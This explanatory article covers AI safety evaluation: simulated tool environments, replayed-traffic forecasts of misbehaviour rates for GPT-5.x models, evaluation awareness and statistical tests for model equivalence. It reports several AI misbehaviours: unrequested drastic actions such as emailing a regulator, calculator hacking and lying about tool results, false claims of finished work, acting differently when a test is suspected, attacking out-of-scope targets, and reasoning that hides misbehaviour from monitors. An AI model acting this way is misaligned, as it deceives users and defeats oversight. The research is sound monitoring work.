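- **Past tool responses.** A searchable database of commands and results from other sessions shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator can look things up in network services but can't change anything in them.

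The codebase is the strongest of these where it applies, because running a command in it produces a real result even if no earlier agent tried that command. The results recorded in the original trajectory become less relevant as the twin's actions diverge from the original agent's, which is when the twin most needs help.

A twin with read-only access to real services can still get different responses from the ones the deployed system got. If the agent posts a message to a colleague and then checks whether it arrived, the real service has no record of the message, so the simulator has to generate a confirmation and store it for the rest of the session. A service may also have changed since the recording, so a lookup would return its current contents instead of the recorded ones.

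To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model two continuations of the same session in random order, one real and one with simulated tools, and asked it to pick the real one. Without any of the four aids, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four, the rate was 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each aid they tested separately also helped on its own.

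### What fooling one judge establishes

The result means this judge could no longer find any reliable sign of the simulation. This is useful because an agent that notices its tools are fake may behave as if someone is testing it. Badly formatted output or inconsistencies about which files exist would reveal the simulation.

But the judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots. Williams and colleagues had also improved the instructions for both over eight rounds, and a judge from outside that process might check for other things. Another reason to doubt the judge's ability is that GPT-5.4 had produced the real sessions and the newer GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. A very good judge might have told them apart by the agents' habits alone, without looking at the tools.

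An average close to 50 per cent can also hide large differences between sessions. With equal numbers of short and long sessions, a simulation that fooled the judge in 90 per cent of the short ones and 9 per cent of the long ones would average 49.5 per cent, even though the judge could easily recognise it in long sessions.

Most importantly, a simulated response can be convincing but wrong. For example, an agent runs a program's tests, one of which would fail with the real tool, but the simulator returns a correctly formatted report that all 212 passed. The judge detects nothing wrong, and the agent reports that it has finished instead of fixing the bug. To catch this, engineers need to know what the real tool would have returned. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests simulators this way, by checking each simulated step against an answer a program computed.

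Another check is to compare how the agents behave in simulated and real sessions. Williams and colleagues reran sessions with GPT-5.4, the model that had originally produced them, and found similar rates of misbehaviour. This is more direct evidence for a forecast of such rates than the judge's score, although it doesn't mean that any single simulated session went the way the real one would have.

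Other models may be much harder to fool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines safety tests in which one model invents a scenario and simulates the tools for another. The researchers had the tested model criticise each simulated step and choose the most realistic version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rated the test as more realistic than a real conversation 10 per cent of the time, and this rose to 26 per cent after the change. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate rose only from 2 to 7 per cent. Each model judged tests of itself, so both the tests and the judges differed, but a success rate measured with one model can't be assumed for another.

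In the more realistic tests, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 behaved worse on average, and GPT-5.5 behaved better. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the original tests consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when the scenario combined written proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody else to turn to. The realistic versions never combined all three, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working for instead.

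## How well has replayed traffic predicted a released model?

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model writes a single reply in a real ChatGPT conversation. Stopping after one reply avoids much of the difficulty of closed-loop testing. Williams and colleagues used the simulation to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. Because the simulation runs before the new model is released, the twin copies the current deployment in everything except the model.

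### Regenerating one reply

Suppose the shop plans to put a new model behind its assistant. Its engineers draw a random sample of last month's customer messages. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest. The new model then answers the message. If 30 of 10,000 new replies promise refunds that the policy doesn't allow, the engineers forecast a rate of 0.3 per cent.

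Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of a behaviour when model X answers prefixes from model Y's deployment, and r(X) for the rate once X is in service. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 was r(5.4 → 5.2), because GPT-5.2 was its predecessor. Before estimating any rates, they used an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet tracked. After the release, they ran the same measurements on real traffic.

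The prefixes still contain the old model's replies, so if a user's fifth message complains about something GPT-5.2 wrote, GPT-5.4 has to answer as though it had written that reply itself. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The study tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content and the treatment of vulnerable users: harassment, hate, extremism, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, graphic violence, help with violent wrongdoing, help with non-violent wrongdoing, self-harm, reinforcing delusions, and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are:

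- inventing or misstating what a tool returned ("lying about tools")
- stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't ("fabricated facts")
- presenting uncertain information as certain
- claiming to have finished a task without doing so
- claiming to be working in the background
- asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task
- claiming first-hand experience of the physical world
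- using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search ("calculator hacking")
- mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested

GPT-5 Thinking graded every real and simulated reply for each behaviour. About 1.3 million conversations remained after exclusions for privacy and technical reasons. Of these, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4's deployment and about 200,000 each from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

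### Forecasts filed before anyone looked

Researchers who already know an outcome can adjust a method, even without meaning to, until it gives the right answer. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by filing their predictions and scoring rules with a public registry on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so they made the new predictions without knowing the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective and had no such protection.

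(The paper places the first filing before the release. But its measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which implies a release on 5 March. The discrepancy may only reflect time zones, and it doesn't affect the blinding.)

The forecasts had two rivals. One was the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which exists for nine of the disallowed-content categories. To convert scores on these prompts into real-world rates, the team fitted a line for each category,

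log q = α log x + β

where x is the share of unsafe replies to the difficult prompts and q is the rate in real use. Each line rested on only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts, and the line forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 11.4.

The preregistered score for a forecast p, when K of N real replies show the behaviour, is

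loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. For each category, the team subtracted the rival's loss from the simulation's and averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore tries every combination of plus and minus signs, about a million for 20 categories, and counts how many favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did. That share is the p-value.

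| Version of the forecasts | Against "rates stay the same" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the real rates | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The corrections in the last row fixed two mistakes that had made the simulation look better by comparison. One was a coding error that weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other was a data entry error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

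The simulation therefore failed to beat the simplest possible forecast. But a p-value of 0.66 doesn't mean that it was worse, because the loss gives most weight to common behaviours and a few categories decided the result. The simulation did much worse than the simple forecast on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Fabricated facts alone moved the total more than four times as much as the 11 disallowed-content categories combined. Without it, the simulation would have had the better total. It would be unfair to drop a category after seeing the results, but a test that depends so heavily on one category provides little evidence about the other 19.

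### The direction of change, and its size

These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Mentions being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
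| Emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive, since the rate tripled and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. However, eight of the 11 disallowed-content forecasts were too low and only two were too high, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. All these rates are for the model without ChatGPT's further filters, so users should see disallowed content less often than this.

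Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts the common ones above the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, reusing GPT-5.2's rates did about as well as the simulation on both measures. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The largest error is a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates.

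The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes, which probably matters more to someone deciding whether to release a model. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over the three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's one mistake was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted that the rate would fall by a third, but the rate rose by two thirds.

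Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. No model had given an unsafe reply to any of its extremism prompts, so the scores couldn't predict a rise or a fall. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Only 4 of the 13 large changes come from the blinded GPT-5.4 study, where the simulation was right all four times and Challenging Prompts twice. Across all nine GPT-5.4 categories, including those that barely changed, each method got seven right.

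Williams and colleagues also found that where a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where the change was smaller. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in the first group, and nobody knows before a release which categories will be in it. Still, the simulation can give warning of a new problem, which is impossible if one assumes that nothing will change.

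### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common misaligned behaviour. It was the only important new kind of misbehaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's deployment in retrospect by replaying prompts from recorded conversations with GPT-5. Their automated audit found a problem behaviour that GPT-5 hadn't shown, so the real prompts were enough to bring it out in the new model. The audit would have found it before release. The team describes this as limited evidence that the audit works, since it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

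Although the method could discover calculator hacking, its forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was the worst in the study. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, when the rate in fact more than tripled.

### Separating old traffic from a faulty test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after the release by simulating GPT-5.4 again, this time on prefixes from its own deployment:

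r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first bracket measures the effect of using old traffic, since only the prefixes change while the model and the test environment stay the same. In the second bracket, the model answers its own traffic in both cases, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. The team reports each ratio as max(a/b, b/a), which is always at least 1.

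The two effects can partly cancel. If the old prefixes raise a rate by 50% and the environment halves it, the forecast is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times the real rate. That looks quite good even though both parts of the method are flawed.

In y = f(w, x, h, c, t, r), rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own traffic keeps the weights (w) and inputs (x) nearly the same, and the random draws (r) average out over enough replies. The remaining factors are hidden state (h), the computing set-up (c) and timing (t), which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore have reduced the measured rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold (21/2.5 ≈ 8).

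Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this, but the paper doesn't identify the setting or component responsible. Tools whose results change over time remain a harder problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in April, called the simulation experimental because GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates sometimes differed significantly on the same traffic. By July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error when GPT-5.5 answered its own traffic was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the disallowed-content errors were small enough to be noise, but several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were not. These figures exclude the error from using old traffic, so they aren't comparable with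 the earlier median of 1.5 for complete forecasts.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared two simulated rates, r(5.6 → 5.5) and r(5.5 → 5.5). If the simulated environment halves both rates, a real rise from 10 to 20 appears as a rise from 5 to 10, and the forecast still predicts a doubling. The comparison fails if the environment affects the two models differently, for example when only the new model tends to use a tool that the simulation handles badly.

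On this basis, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40 per cent and bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40 per cent, with little change in other disallowed content. It counted a change as significant at p < 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories. With ten categories, that threshold produces about one false alarm on average when nothing has changed. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but an earlier version of the pipeline had missed most of the cases in GPT-5.4.

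The improvements changed the pipeline so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates, so their accuracy is unknown. OpenAI could partly check its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation of employees' coding sessions, with another model simulating the tools, suggested that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored Sol's real use inside the company, it saw increases of similar size.

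### Traffic changes from week to week

A model's measured behaviour also drifts after its release. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates throughout the earlier models' deployments. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. A change of model made the larger difference only in the categories that varied most.

OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the comparison can't separate changes in what people asked from changes in how the system handled it. Either way, a forecast of a new model's rate is a forecast for a particular few weeks. The shop would have the same problem if it forecast January's refusals from December's conversations, because many January customers are returning presents.

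The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study date from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March. Even the most recent prefixes were therefore nearly six weeks old when the GPT-5.4 period began, and many came from the Christmas holidays. The team chose a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks that using only recent traffic might have worked better.

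Recent traffic can't show how a new model will behave in uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can book flights and the old one couldn't, hardly anyone will have asked the old one to. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which cover successive models in one series, don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

### Models that recognise a test

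A twin may also behave differently because its model recognises that it is in a test. Suppose every order in the shop's test database belongs to "Test Customer". A model that notices this may follow the refund policy strictly, even though it would have been careless with a real customer. OpenAI has written that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

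Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2 on its own traffic. In the most direct test, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a complete conversation and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

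| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included programming and mathematics benchmarks and tests for scheming and cheating. The detector seems to have identified them mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

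The detector shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, but the monitors of its reasoning are better evidence of whether it thought about being tested while it worked. In the tests for scheming and cheating, a monitor also judged that metagaming often influenced the model's actions, with average scores of about 50 and 73 out of 100, compared with less than 0.1 for both real and simulated conversations. A monitor that reads reasoning can't prove what caused a decision, but the difference in scores is very large.

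Oddly, models showed slightly less awareness of being tested in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply to the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen more often in real use. If so, the simulation included too few of these events, and it may also have left out situations that lead to misbehaviour.

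Later models have made the problem harder. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original, real sessions. Several models produced those sessions, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than the simulation. However, OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in production and in simulation, which suggests that the simulation had little effect on that behaviour.

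The simulation covered 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for seriously objectionable actions and Sol received 73. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol. Openly stated awareness of being tested is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's better result, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, was more cautious about its results, which came from invented scenarios instead of replayed traffic. OpenAI reports that Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

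Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises with simulated internet access. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute hasn't yet established whether Astra attacked only because it thought nothing was real. If so, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

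### The same grader before and after

The forecast rates and the rates measured after release both depend on an AI grader, so they can match even when both are wrong. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies contain a false promise. The grader finds them all but also wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the other replies, which adds 20 false alarms and makes the measured rate 30. If the new model doubles the true rate to 20, the measured rate rises only to 40. Engineers could forecast 40 correctly and still think the problem had grown by a third.

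OpenAI notes that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to produce more false positives. In GPT-5.5's simulation, fabricated facts appeared to become more common, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had caused false positives, perhaps more for one model than for the other. Unsafe replies also appeared to rise from 6 to 13 per cent on the Challenging Prompts for hate, but OpenAI found that the increase came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations.

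Some graders, including the one for fabricated facts, rely on the model's reasoning, so they work only while models reason openly. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If a future model stops writing down that it is inventing a fact, the measured rate of fabrication will fall in both the simulation and real use, so the check after release won't reveal the mistake.

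### Failures too rare for the sample

Rare behaviours are hard to forecast even with a perfect grader. The forecast rate for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 4.6. In a sample of 200,000 replies, that forecast would rest on only two or three cases, so one case more or less would change it by about 40 per cent.

Williams and colleagues also preregistered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit of about 700,000 conversations would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour at the threshold rate would occur 20 times on average, with about a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. For ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5 per cent. The audit found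 nothing new, which supports the prediction. But the calculation accounts only for sampling variation, and it assumes that the audit can recognise a previously undescribed behaviour from ten cases.

More data only slowly reduces the uncertainty about rare behaviour. None of Astra's 54,218 simulated coding tasks received the highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level.

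Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The shop could take half its sample from disputes over expensive items, even if these make up only 1 per cent of its conversations. It would see many more of the failures it worries about and could still estimate how common they are overall. But the shop has to guess where the failures are, and the method can't find failures that only a new ability of the model makes possible.

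## How can one tell whether a twin matches?

Suppose the shop's engineers replay 1,000 recorded refund requests through a new twin, and its decision differs from the live assistant's in 60 of them. They can't yet tell whether that is a good result. The twin may have received slightly different prompts, or the live assistant may disagree with itself just as often. A sound test has four steps:

1. Check that both systems receive identical inputs after all processing.
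2. Measure the noise floor by running the live system against itself.
3. Compare the twin with the live system at the level of match that the use requires.
4. If they differ by more than the noise floor, swap one component at a time to find the cause.

### Identical inputs

A customer's message passes through several programs before it reaches the model, so the engineers should compare the exact prompts that the two models receive, token by token. Both systems can save a hash of the prompt for each request. If the two hashes for a request differ, the engineers need to find and fix the first differing token before they compare replies.

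Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested image and text classifiers that conversion tools had adapted for phones and other hardware. Rane prepared each image once and gave every version of the model the same numbers, bit for bit, because a difference in resizing could otherwise have looked like a fault in the conversion. Rane also ran the original model twice and got bit-identical scores, which showed that the test set-up added no differences of its own.

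### The live system against itself

The shop's engineers can measure the noise floor by sending the same requests to the live assistant twice, with payments switched off and the date fixed, and counting how often its decision changes. Two runs a minute apart may reach the same server under the same load, so the repeats should cover quiet hours, busy hours and restarts.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measures several sources of noise in two Cloudflare models that choose one answer from a fixed list. Its aim was to find out how much quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, changes the answers. The table shows how many of the same 2,400 decisions changed in each comparison.

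| What differed between the two runs | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, a serving program | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit weights | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit weights | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit weights | 20 | 22 |
| Serving program | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size (1 or 8) | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
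| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 139 | 84–136 |

A twin with 4-bit weights would clearly differ from a 16-bit original by more than noise. With 8-bit weights the result is less clear, because the smallest effect, 21 decisions, is about the same size as the effect of restarting the 4-bit version.

A single restart is not enough to measure the noise floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started a third copy of the larger model with 4-bit weights, the number of changed decisions ranged from 4 to 22, depending on which two copies they compared. Even if none of 2,400 decisions changes, the true rate could be as high as 0.15 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

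Building the twin can also add noise. Some 8-bit conversions use a sample of images to choose how to round the model's numbers. Rane converted one image classifier twice with different samples, and the two versions disagreed on 3.44 per cent of images. One of them disagreed with the original on 4.07 per cent, so much of the difference between twin and original may depend on which sample the engineer used.

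### When counting mismatches misleads

If the live assistant refuses a borderline request 30 per cent of the time, two of its own runs disagree 42 per cent of the time, which is the noise floor. A twin that refuses 40 per cent of the time would disagree with it in 46 per cent of pairs, barely above that floor. A twin that never refuses would disagree in only 30 per cent of pairs, which is below the floor even though its refusal rate is far off.

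Counting mismatches therefore works well only when the live system nearly always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, engineers have to use the same random draws in both systems or compare the distributions of their outputs.

### Comparing one reply, token by token

To reconstruct an incident, engineers should start at the first token where the twin's reply differs from the recorded one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) used the size of the numerical noise and the gaps between the top two tokens' scores to predict how often outputs would differ between GPUs. The median ratio of predicted to measured differences was 1.5. If a twin diverges many times more often than this method predicts, rounding is probably not the only cause.

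Even when a twin produces the same words as the deployed system, comparing their token probabilities can reveal a difference. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared serving programs this way and found numerical drift in text that still matched, with more drift in reasoning models. Probabilities after the first differing token aren't comparable.

If both systems save the numbers computed inside the model, engineers can also compare them layer by layer. On matching hardware and software, the first layer that isn't bit-identical shows where the calculations diverged. On different chips, engineers need to set a tolerance for differences. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets it at twice the largest error seen in runs known to be correct. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that errors in BF16 were too large for a meaningful guarantee, because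 an attacker could hide real changes within the tolerance.

Comparing sampled replies also requires giving both systems the same random seed, as *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same random numbers, so both systems should choose the same token unless their scores differ.

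The verifier feeds the recorded prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in one pass. At each position, it calculates

d = (highest total) − (total of the token in the recorded reply)

Suppose the copy scores "approve" at 5.0 and "refuse" at 4.8, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.5 to add to them. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the copy would choose "refuse". If the live system wrote "refuse", d is 0. If it wrote "approve", d is 5.3 − 5.1 = 0.2, which rounding might explain. A d of 6 would suggest a different model, setting or seed. Because the copy always reads the recorded text, one mismatched token doesn't invalidate the comparison at later positions.

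Karvonen and colleagues capped extreme values of d, then averaged it over many tokens. They set the threshold using correct runs on two types of GPU, with the model on one GPU or spread over four. Then they changed one thing at a time. They could identify 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's cache had been compressed to 8 bits.

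Accepting a wide range of set-ups makes small faults harder to detect. With one mixture-of-experts model, the test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the threshold covered both types of GPU. Another serving program, running the same model correctly, differed about as much as the compressed cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main threshold and said that users have to decide whether to accept such a difference.

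In tests, compressed fingerprints of the numbers inside the model also revealed 4-bit weights from two tokens. The live system has to save these fingerprints as it runs, and they can't show whether it sampled the tokens correctly. Cryptographic proofs of the calculation exist too, but *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that they take about 13.9 hours for one inference.

### A two-sample test in full

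A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for customers who suspect that a company has altered the model it sells access to. The same test can compare a twin's outputs with the original's.

Their main design uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia. Each system writes an average of ten continuations per prompt, of up to 50 tokens each, at temperature 1. The similarity of two continuations of the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

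MMD = S(live, live) + S(twin, twin) − 2 × S(live, twin)

where each S is the average similarity between two outputs from the systems named. If both systems have the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and the MMD is close to zero.

The formula detects the twin that never refuses. If each decision is treated as a one-token reply, two live decisions match with probability 0.58, two of the twin's always match, and a live decision matches the twin's with probability 0.7. The MMD is then 0.58 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.18. For a twin that also refuses 30 per cent of the time, it is 0.58 + 0.58 − 1.16 = 0.

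To test whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, engineers can pool all the outputs, randomly relabel half as "live" and half as "twin", and recalculate the MMD. They repeat this, say, 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the relabellings give an MMD at least as large as the original, they conclude that the systems differ.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. With ten continuations per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that were quantised or that watermarked their text with a hidden statistical pattern. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed detectably from the weights Meta had published, even though the test accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions as genuine.

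The test compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose the live assistant writes "Refund approved" half the time and "Request refused" the other half, while a faulty twin writes "Refund refused" and "Request approved" equally often. Each word is equally common at its position in both systems, so the MMD is zero even though the two never give the same reply.

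*AgentProv* (2026) applies an MMD to agents' choice of tool instead of their wording. The shop could use this to compare how often each system looks up an order, issues a refund or passes the customer to a human.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Token probabilities carry more information than the tokens themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send each system the single letter "x" ten times and record the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. They average each candidate token's log probabilities over the ten requests, then take the difference between the two systems. They use the average size of these differences as the test statistic and shuffle the labels again to check whether it could be due to chance.

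They tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. A randomly chosen altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. The method can't detect a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes long replies shorter. Also, only 23 per cent of the commercial services they reached return the probabilities it needs.

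Where token probabilities aren't available, one can test a twin with prompts that leave the model's most likely first tokens nearly tied. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts to which a model gives more than one first token at temperature 0. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token. They monitored 53 services with such prompts for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a model replacement in the provider's public change log. But the variation can come from changes in batch size, so a twin on an idle server might always give the same token and fail the test even with the right weights.

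A fault that affects only some requests, like Anthropic's misrouted traffic in 2025, is harder to detect. TokenRhythm Technologies studied a similar case in *API-TAIL* (2026), where a dishonest provider sends 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ, for example in temperature or default instructions, so a test's threshold has to allow for that. With such a threshold and 200 requests, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected the substitution.

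*API-TAIL*'s own test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies. It then counts the replies that are still very improbable for the model the provider claims to use. It detected the main substitutes in 33 to 100 per cent of simulated audits, depending on the model and settings. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. An older release of the same model, substituted on the developer's own platform, was much harder to detect. The test caught it in 42 per cent of audits that used short replies and fixed settings, but in none that used longer replies and the provider's default settings.

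### How many turns a rare behaviour needs

For a forecast of rare failures, the engineers need to compare how often each system produces them. Suppose the live assistant makes a false promise in 20 of every 100,000 turns and the twin in 40. The number of turns needed from each system is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.0002 and p₂ = 0.0004, n is about 118,000, and the engineers would expect about 24 false promises from the live assistant and 47 from the twin. To distinguish a rate of 20 per 100,000 from a rate of 25 per 100,000, they would need about 1.4 million turns from each.

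The shop won't know the rates in advance, so it could run a small pilot first. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses such a pilot to predict how many queries an audit will need, and reuses the pilot's responses in the audit.

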